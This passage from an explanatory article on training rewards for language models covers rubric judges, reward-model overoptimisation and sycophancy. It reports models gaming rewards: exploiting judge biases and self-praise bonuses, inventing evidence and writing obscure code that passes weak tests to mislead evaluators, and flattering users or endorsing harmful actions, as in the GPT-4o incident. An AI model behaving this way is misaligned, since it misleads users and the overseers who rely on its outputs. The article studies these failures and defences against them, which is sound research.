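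The reference answer alone accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the plain mark and the best rubric. A model could write a rubric as useful as a human one, but only when given a good answer. As with BLEU, a reward that looks cheap and automatic depends partly on whoever wrote the reference.

The exact weights seem to matter little. In another test, removing the category labels gave 38.8%, against 37.2% with them. Using only the essential criteria gave 34.9%, so a wide range of criteria helped more than careful weighting.

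Rubrics also don't clearly beat rewards learned from preferences. Jiang and colleagues compared several rewards for open-ended prompts, including a rubric judge. The two Qwen models trained with the rubric judge scored 28.3 and 37.2, within about half a point of those trained with the preference-based reward model.

### How well AI judges agree with people

On ordinary chat, strong AI judges agree with human preferences over 80% of the time, according to the studies that *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

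AI judges and human raters agree less on some tasks. For *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three volunteers and an AI judge used the same rubrics to score work that people had produced with chatbots. The correlation between the judge's scores and the volunteers' average was 0.58 for images, 0.17 for outreach and 0.16 for invented acronyms. Overall, the volunteers agreed with each other about as weakly, so the judge was not necessarily worse than a person, but the results suggest that neither would reward good acronyms consistently.

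An AI judge can also match people on average and still have biases that people lack. AI judges rate a reply's wordiness mostly by its length. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlation between length and rated wordiness was 0.87 for the judges and 0.44 for people, who perhaps noticed whether the words were needed. Judges also tend to favour their own text, and the order of two replies can affect their judgments. AI essay graders give lower marks than human graders and deduct points for small errors that people overlook.

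Common ways to reduce errors by AI judges include swapping the order of the replies and averaging several judges. But averaging only cancels errors that differ from judge to judge, so any bias they share remains. Breaking a judgement into yes-or-no questions also improves agreement, and Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped small judge models most.

An AI judge that agrees with human raters 80% of the time may be good enough to rank finished chatbots. Training needs a more reliable judge, because the policy produces many replies and the optimiser reinforces those the judge overrates.

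### Full marks for worse answers

The bicarbonate rubric is vulnerable to a judging error. One criterion requires the steps to 780 mEq followed by a safer dose. The long reply gives only the steps, so it should get no credit. If the judge gives it credit by mistake, its reward rises from 0.38 to 0.51, and this dangerous reply scores higher than the safe one.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the judge's marks. The most common mistake, at 36% of cases, was giving credit for criteria that the reply only partly met. In most of the other cases, the judge inferred something that the reply hadn't said, or accepted a remark on roughly the right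 topic.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Among the medical criteria that the model had newly learned to satisfy, the share that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The difference also appeared in HealthBench scores, which peaked at step 200 with GPT-4o-mini and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, but were still improving at the end of training with the stronger judge. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so longer training might have shrunk their gains.

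Training with a stronger judge still made replies worse in some ways. When given the rubrics, the panel preferred the model trained with that judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training had made replies more complete (up 1.07 on a seven-point scale), but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise (down 2.91).

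The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a reply should include, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% to things it should avoid. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this explanation by changing the weights. They also didn't have people compare the replies, though the panel's decisions on single criteria matched those of human experts about as well as experts match each other.

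It is usually hard to tell which of a judge's biases a model has exploited, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced known biases in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever a reply contained a chosen feature, such as a particular word, a blessing or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments. Training on medical rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

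The model started exploiting a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good replies. On instruction-following tasks, it took about 116 training steps to start exploiting the favoured words and 478 for self-praise. The biases that are hardest to separate from quality may therefore be the first that models exploit.

### Sturdier rubrics

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a judge only for criteria that a program couldn't check. Their questions were about images, and a reply might have to name the time shown on a clock and also describe the scene. To check the time, a language model copied it from the reply and a program compared it with the right one. The language model never saw the right time, so it couldn't copy that by mistake.

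Their reward also stops extra points from making up for a serious failure:

R = m × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ)

Here sⱼ is the score on criterion j, and m is 0 if the reply fails an essential criterion, partly misses two of them or breaks a format rule. On three training datasets, this method scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 tests than rewarding only the final answer.

In the bicarbonate example, both replies would now earn nothing. The long one fails the criterion on the dose, and the short one fails the criterion on the formula, which GPT-4o also marked as essential. A doctor might well disagree that the formula is essential, since the patient needs the right dose and not the arithmetic. Weights may matter little when scores are added up, but somebody has to choose the essential criteria carefully if failing one means earning nothing.

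Other researchers change the rubric to make it harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, while scoring all replies to the same prompt on the same criteria. A trick that satisfies one criterion is then rewarded only some of the time. Leaving out 30% to 50% worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes simulating how a model might exploit a rubric and repairing the rubric accordingly, so that developers don't have to wait for the tricks to appear in training.

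Developers can also stop training earlier, using a check that doesn't require an outside judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write replies given the rubric, then measured how much less likely it was to produce the same replies without it. This gap shrinks as the model learns the criteria. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking around the time the panel's score peaked, although the training reward was still rising.

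### Rubrics from experts

An expert can write criteria that a model would miss. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models writing medical rubrics captured the general intent of human-written ones but not their fine clinical detail. Showing the models a few human-written rubrics helped, even randomly chosen ones. The gap is narrowing. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a model draft several rubrics, test them on sample replies, and add or remove criteria. Scores from these rubrics matched scores from expert-written ones 9% better than scores from the best competing method did.

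Without human guidance, models may write rubrics that favor their own style. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the first AI-written rubrics for sections of research papers ranked a model's text above experts' text. These rubrics were long checklists of claims and results, which rewarded fitting a condensed version of the whole paper into every section. The researchers then used examples of expert writing to revise the instructions for making rubrics, and by the fourth revision the experts' text ranked higher.

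Researchers can derive a rubric from experts' feedback instead of asking the experts to write it. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to turn users' questions into better search queries. Experts graded about 100 queries and explained each grade. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria, such as keeping the names and numbers in the question, and checked an AI judge's scores against expert grades they had held back. After this check, they used the judge for training, together with a program that scored the search results.

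The combined reward improved search results by up to 6% over a simple hit-or-miss reward. It also gave GRPO more to learn from, because attempts at the same question earned different rewards in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% under the simple reward. However, the test used general-knowledge questions with known answers, so it is stronger evidence for partial credit than for using experts.

### A written reward or human feedback in advance?

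These methods differ in what they leave to people:

| Method | People decided | A model decided |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | The rules, whether a conversation broke one, and which reply was better | The scores during training |
| Constitutional AI | The principles, and which reply was more helpful | Which reply was less harmful |
| Rubrics as Rewards | The weights, and some of the reference answers | The criteria in most runs, and whether a reply met them |
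| Vanguard's rubric | About 100 grades with reasons | Whether a query met the criteria |

Training on a rubric can look like a return to classical reinforcement learning. The developer fixes the rubric and the judge beforehand, and nobody reads the outputs during training. The reward is predefined, like the score of a game, except that part of it is written in English instead of code.

But a rubric's wording doesn't determine the reward by itself. Mahmoud and colleagues changed only the judge, keeping the rubrics and all other settings the same, and the trained models were quite different. Unlike ROUGE, which gives the same score on any computer, a criterion such as "explains the risk" depends on what the judge counts as an explanation. Judges learn that from human writing and, if they are chat models, usually from human raters too. On this view, a rubric is human feedback that people give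 once, in general form, instead of case by case.

Gunjal and colleagues' results support both views. The first view is about how the training runs, and the second is about where its standards come from. With the same judge, adding a rubric based on a reference answer raised the HealthBench score from 23.9% to 35.9%, so the judge's general assessment of quality was a poor substitute for written criteria. Open-ended tasks don't always require human feedback in the narrow sense of people comparing the system's own outputs, but all of these methods rely on it in the broader sense of any human judgement about what makes a reply good.

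A rubric written before training has the same drawback as the comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected in advance for Pong, because its author hasn't seen what the model will do to satisfy it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the medical answers became bloated and less accurate, but the rubric scores didn't reflect this. The problem became apparent only when the judges compared whole replies without the rubric, much as human raters do.

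## How training on human approval goes wrong

A person who reads a whole reply can notice that it is bloated, even if it satisfies every item on a rubric. But people sometimes approve of bad replies, and a reward model trained on their choices predicts their approval. A bad reply can therefore get a high score either because the reward model mispredicts what raters would choose or because raters would choose that reply.

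Training makes such errors more common. It favours high scores, and an error in a reply's favour raises its score just as real quality does. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a simple case in which a reply's score is its true quality plus a random error. If both follow bell curves, a reply that scores s points above average is better than average by only this much:

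expected quality = s × V_quality / (V_quality + V_error)

Each V is a variance, which measures how widely the values spread. If the two variances are equal, a reply that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better, and the other point comes from luck.

In this simple case, choosing replies with higher scores still improves them, though by less than the increase in score. Real training can make replies worse. Gao and colleagues think this happens mostly because the policy starts to write text unlike anything the reward model was trained on. If raters usually preferred longer answers in the sample they judged, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when they are far longer than people would read.

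### How much optimisation a reward model can take

The overtrained summariser that wrote about a "28yo dude" had already shown that quality can fall while the predicted reward rises. Measuring this carefully would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead of people. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons, optimised replies to score highly on the smaller models, and used the large model to check whether the replies had improved.

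They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, called best-of-n, leaves the policy unchanged, has it write n replies to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the true quality rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed this formula:

R = d(a − bd)

For reinforcement learning, the gain in true quality is R = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model.

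Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. Best-of-n then gives these results:

| Replies to choose from | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 0.75 |

Writing more than 148 replies makes the chosen one worse, even though its score keeps rising. The numbers in this example are invented, but the shape of the curve is well supported. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

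Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than guessing. A larger policy started out better than a smaller one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty worked like stopping early, because it limited how far the policy moved without improving its quality at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Their formula also suggests that collecting new comparisons during training should help. Covering the same distance d in k rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final quality by b × d × log k if the constants stayed the same in every round.

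Later work found the same problem in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

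Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The idea behind the proof is that comparisons can only help a policy choose among the kinds of reply they cover, and that the best of many random draws improves slowly. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above it. A developer should therefore let K grow in proportion to log M. A smaller K wastes some of what the comparisons could teach, while a larger one risks overoptimisation.

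To test the rule, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The peak quality fitted the square root of log M very well, where M is the number of comparisons, even when random noise reversed about a third of the judgements. The data barely distinguish this rule from growth in proportion to log M, but either way, each improvement takes many times more comparisons than the last. The tests used best-of-n and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning, without training a policy.

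Developers can also train and combine several reward models, or lower a reply's score when its quality is uncertain. Aouad and colleagues cite findings that such methods reduce overoptimisation, but one cited paper concludes that combining reward models doesn't eliminate it.

The judge in both sets of experiments was a model, so these results don't count against human feedback itself. An AI judge's comparisons would cause the same problem if a developer collected one batch and trained on it without limit. But the experiments leave out a problem that fresh comparisons can't fix. People can prefer the worse reply, as Gao and colleagues point out, whereas the experiments defined true quality as the judge's scores.

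### Persuasive wrong answers

People may approve of a wrong answer because they can't tell it is wrong, so training for approval could teach a model to be convincing instead of correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

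For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward learned from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people check code. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

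The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task | Reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
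| Reading | Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, people approved of more answers, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. When the reward was learned from judgements of arguments, readers misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, whereas guessing would get half wrong. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so the evaluators hadn't become lazy.

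The trained reading model supported wrong answers with invented evidence that sounded relevant, and it contradicted itself less. When it wrongly argued that open-access publishing would bring publishers more money, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the tests people tended to write. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official ones. Before this training, the model had written a clearer program that passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its error was easy to find.

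Wen and colleagues adapted a method that detects faulty code by examining a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code under certain conditions, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own programming model.

The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the time limits were strict. People with much more time to read the passage would probably have caught more of the errors. In the programming task, a program computed the reward, so that part of the experiment shows the danger of any shallow check, whether a person or a computer performs it.

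Still, this failure limits human feedback, because more raters don't help if they all miss the same error. Where somebody knows the right answer, a developer can reward correctness directly. When Wen and colleagues did this, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. For open-ended tasks, raters may need help, such as another model that criticises the answer or a way to divide the question into smaller ones. Wen and colleagues note that most research on such help hasn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

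### Do raters prefer agreement?

A chatbot can easily please a user who states a belief by agreeing with it. *Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear, especially by agreeing with a false belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports sycophancy in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to have written it. When the user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often accepted the mistake, even though they could name the right poet when asked. If a user objected to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

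All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicted the raters' choices from these features. The formula was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

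Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply a rater would choose. But no feature of a reply changed its probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies. Raters and reward models tended to prefer a correction to a well-written reply that confirmed the user's mistake, but not reliably.

Optimising replies against the reward model used for Claude 2 increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. The researchers also made a less sycophantic version of this reward model, without collecting new judgements, by scoring replies as part of a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. Choosing the highest-scoring of many replies with this version gave more truthful answers, so the reward model was sensitive to truthfulness but did not always give it enough weight.

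Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. They compared three collections of human preferences. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

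| Collection | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the preference for agreement was weak overall and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The large exception was in Chatbot Arena, where users clearly favoured replies that supported invalid claims about morality or relationships. Raters in Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected in five countries to study diverse values, slightly disfavoured such replies. The collections also contain different prompts and replies, so differences between the raters may not fully explain this result.

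Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that made an AI judge favour sycophantic replies. They then trained a small Llama model on rubrics that either emphasised or played down these values. Training on the rubrics that emphasised them led to about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. Some sycophancy also arises after training. Placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models.

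How much human raters favor flattery can vary, and so can how much a reward model learns to favor it. Developers can change who judges, what instructions the judges get and how many of the users' claims are false.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the effect from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Suppose that a user has stated a false belief, that the starting model agrees with it with probability p, and that every agreeing reply scores g points higher than every correcting one. After training, the probability of agreement is:

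p′ = p e^(g/β) / (p e^(g/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time and g is 0.5. With β = 0.25, the factor e^(g/β) is e², or 7.39. The new probability is 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.8), or 65%. Weaker or stronger penalties give different results:

| β | Agreement if agreeing scores 0.5 higher | Agreement if correcting scores 0.5 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 8% |
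| 0.25 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 0.2% |

The same training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which kind of reply gets the higher reward. Training has little effect if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief. With β = 0.25 and g = 0.5, a model that agrees once in 1,000 replies would still agree less than 1% of the time after training.

Real scores vary within each kind of reply, so the averages can be misleading. Suppose every correcting reply scores 0.5, while 90% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, score 2. Agreeing replies average only 0.2. With β = 2, training reduces agreement slightly, from 20% to 19%. With β = 0.25, it increases agreement to 91%, because the charming replies become much more likely.

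The gap in scores comes from the raters' comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing reply over a correcting one 62% of the time, which is enough to raise agreement from 20% to 65% in the example. Which kind of reply gets the higher average reward depends on the average of the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), over pairs of an agreeing and a correcting reply, where P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing one. It doesn't depend only on which kind wins more often. If raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine such pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, the agreeing reply wins most of the comparisons, but correction gets the higher average reward.

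Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shared mistakes would be most common when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, so the researchers predict, but haven't tested, that using separate raters would reduce sycophancy.

To measure how often real reward models give higher scores to agreement than to correction, researchers used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and publicly available reward models scored them. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions, and on those questions the reward models would push a policy towards sycophancy.

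The researchers had instructed the model to agree or to correct, so these replies may differ from what a chatbot would write without such instructions. But the gap between the scores for agreement and correction also predicted how sycophancy changed in ordinary replies from a different model. Choosing the highest-scoring of many replies increased sycophancy on questions where agreement had scored higher, and reduced it where correction had scored higher.

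Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. If training would otherwise increase agreement, the smallest penalty that prevents this is:

λ = β log(m_agree / m_correct)

Here m_agree is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing replies, where r is a reply's score, and m_correct is the same average over its correcting replies. In the first example, the ratio is e², so λ is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing. The model then agrees 20% of the time, as it did before training. Of all the policies that don't increase agreement, this one stays closest to the policy ordinary RLHF would produce, so it should keep most of the other benefits.

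The penalty requires a program that can reliably detect agreement. Developers must also know that the user's belief is false, because penalising all agreement would teach a model to contradict users who are right. Agreement can be hard to detect, since a reply may support a belief just by leaving out the evidence against it. A policy trained against an unreliable detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty mathematically but didn't train a model with it. They cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

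### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

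OpenAI's account doesn't give the weight of each signal, but invented numbers show how such a change could work. Suppose the main reward scores an agreeing reply 0.5 points lower than a correction, while the thumbs reward scores it 1 point higher. If the thumbs reward has 20% of the weight, the correction scores 0.2 points higher overall. At 40%, the agreeing reply scores 0.1 points higher. With β = 0.25, a model that started out agreeing 20% of the time would agree 10% of the time with the lower weight and 27% with the higher one, although neither reward has changed.

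Before the release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to check this. The company trusted the users' response and completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

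The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that had become a reward. A model trained to get more of them should do well on such a test whether or not its advice is good. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The incident is evidence against using quick user ratings without a strong enough counterweight. It is weaker evidence against human judgement in general, since the early warning came from people who had spent time with the model and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave. The company has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a release over concerns about behaviour even when user trials look good.

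### What agreeable chatbots do to their users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that people like flattery about their own lives. This makes users' ratings a worse guide. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. When users described harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, 47% of the replies that took a clear position endorsed the action.

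On general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher. For these questions and the Reddit posts combined, Stanford University (2026) gives a figure of 49%. Both figures seem to mean percentage points, since people's rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical.

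After the live conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about 1 point more convinced on a seven-point scale that they were right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger for the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Making the reply sound warmer or more neutral didn't significantly change its effect on their judgement, and neither did telling people that it came from an AI system.

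Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair".

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral replies as support. They therefore can't separate the harm done by flattery from the good done by criticism. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions just after they read the reply or finished the conversation, and didn't follow up to see who apologised.

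Even so, the results are a serious problem for rewards based on a user's immediate approval. The user knows more about the conflict than any rater, but also has a reason to prefer a flattering account of it. Counting return visits wouldn't remove this bias, since people were more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them. The Reddit voters had no stake in the conflicts and were willing to say that the writer was wrong, so a developer could ask outsiders to judge such advice. It could also ask users some weeks later whether they had made up with the other person. Either method would cost far more than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.
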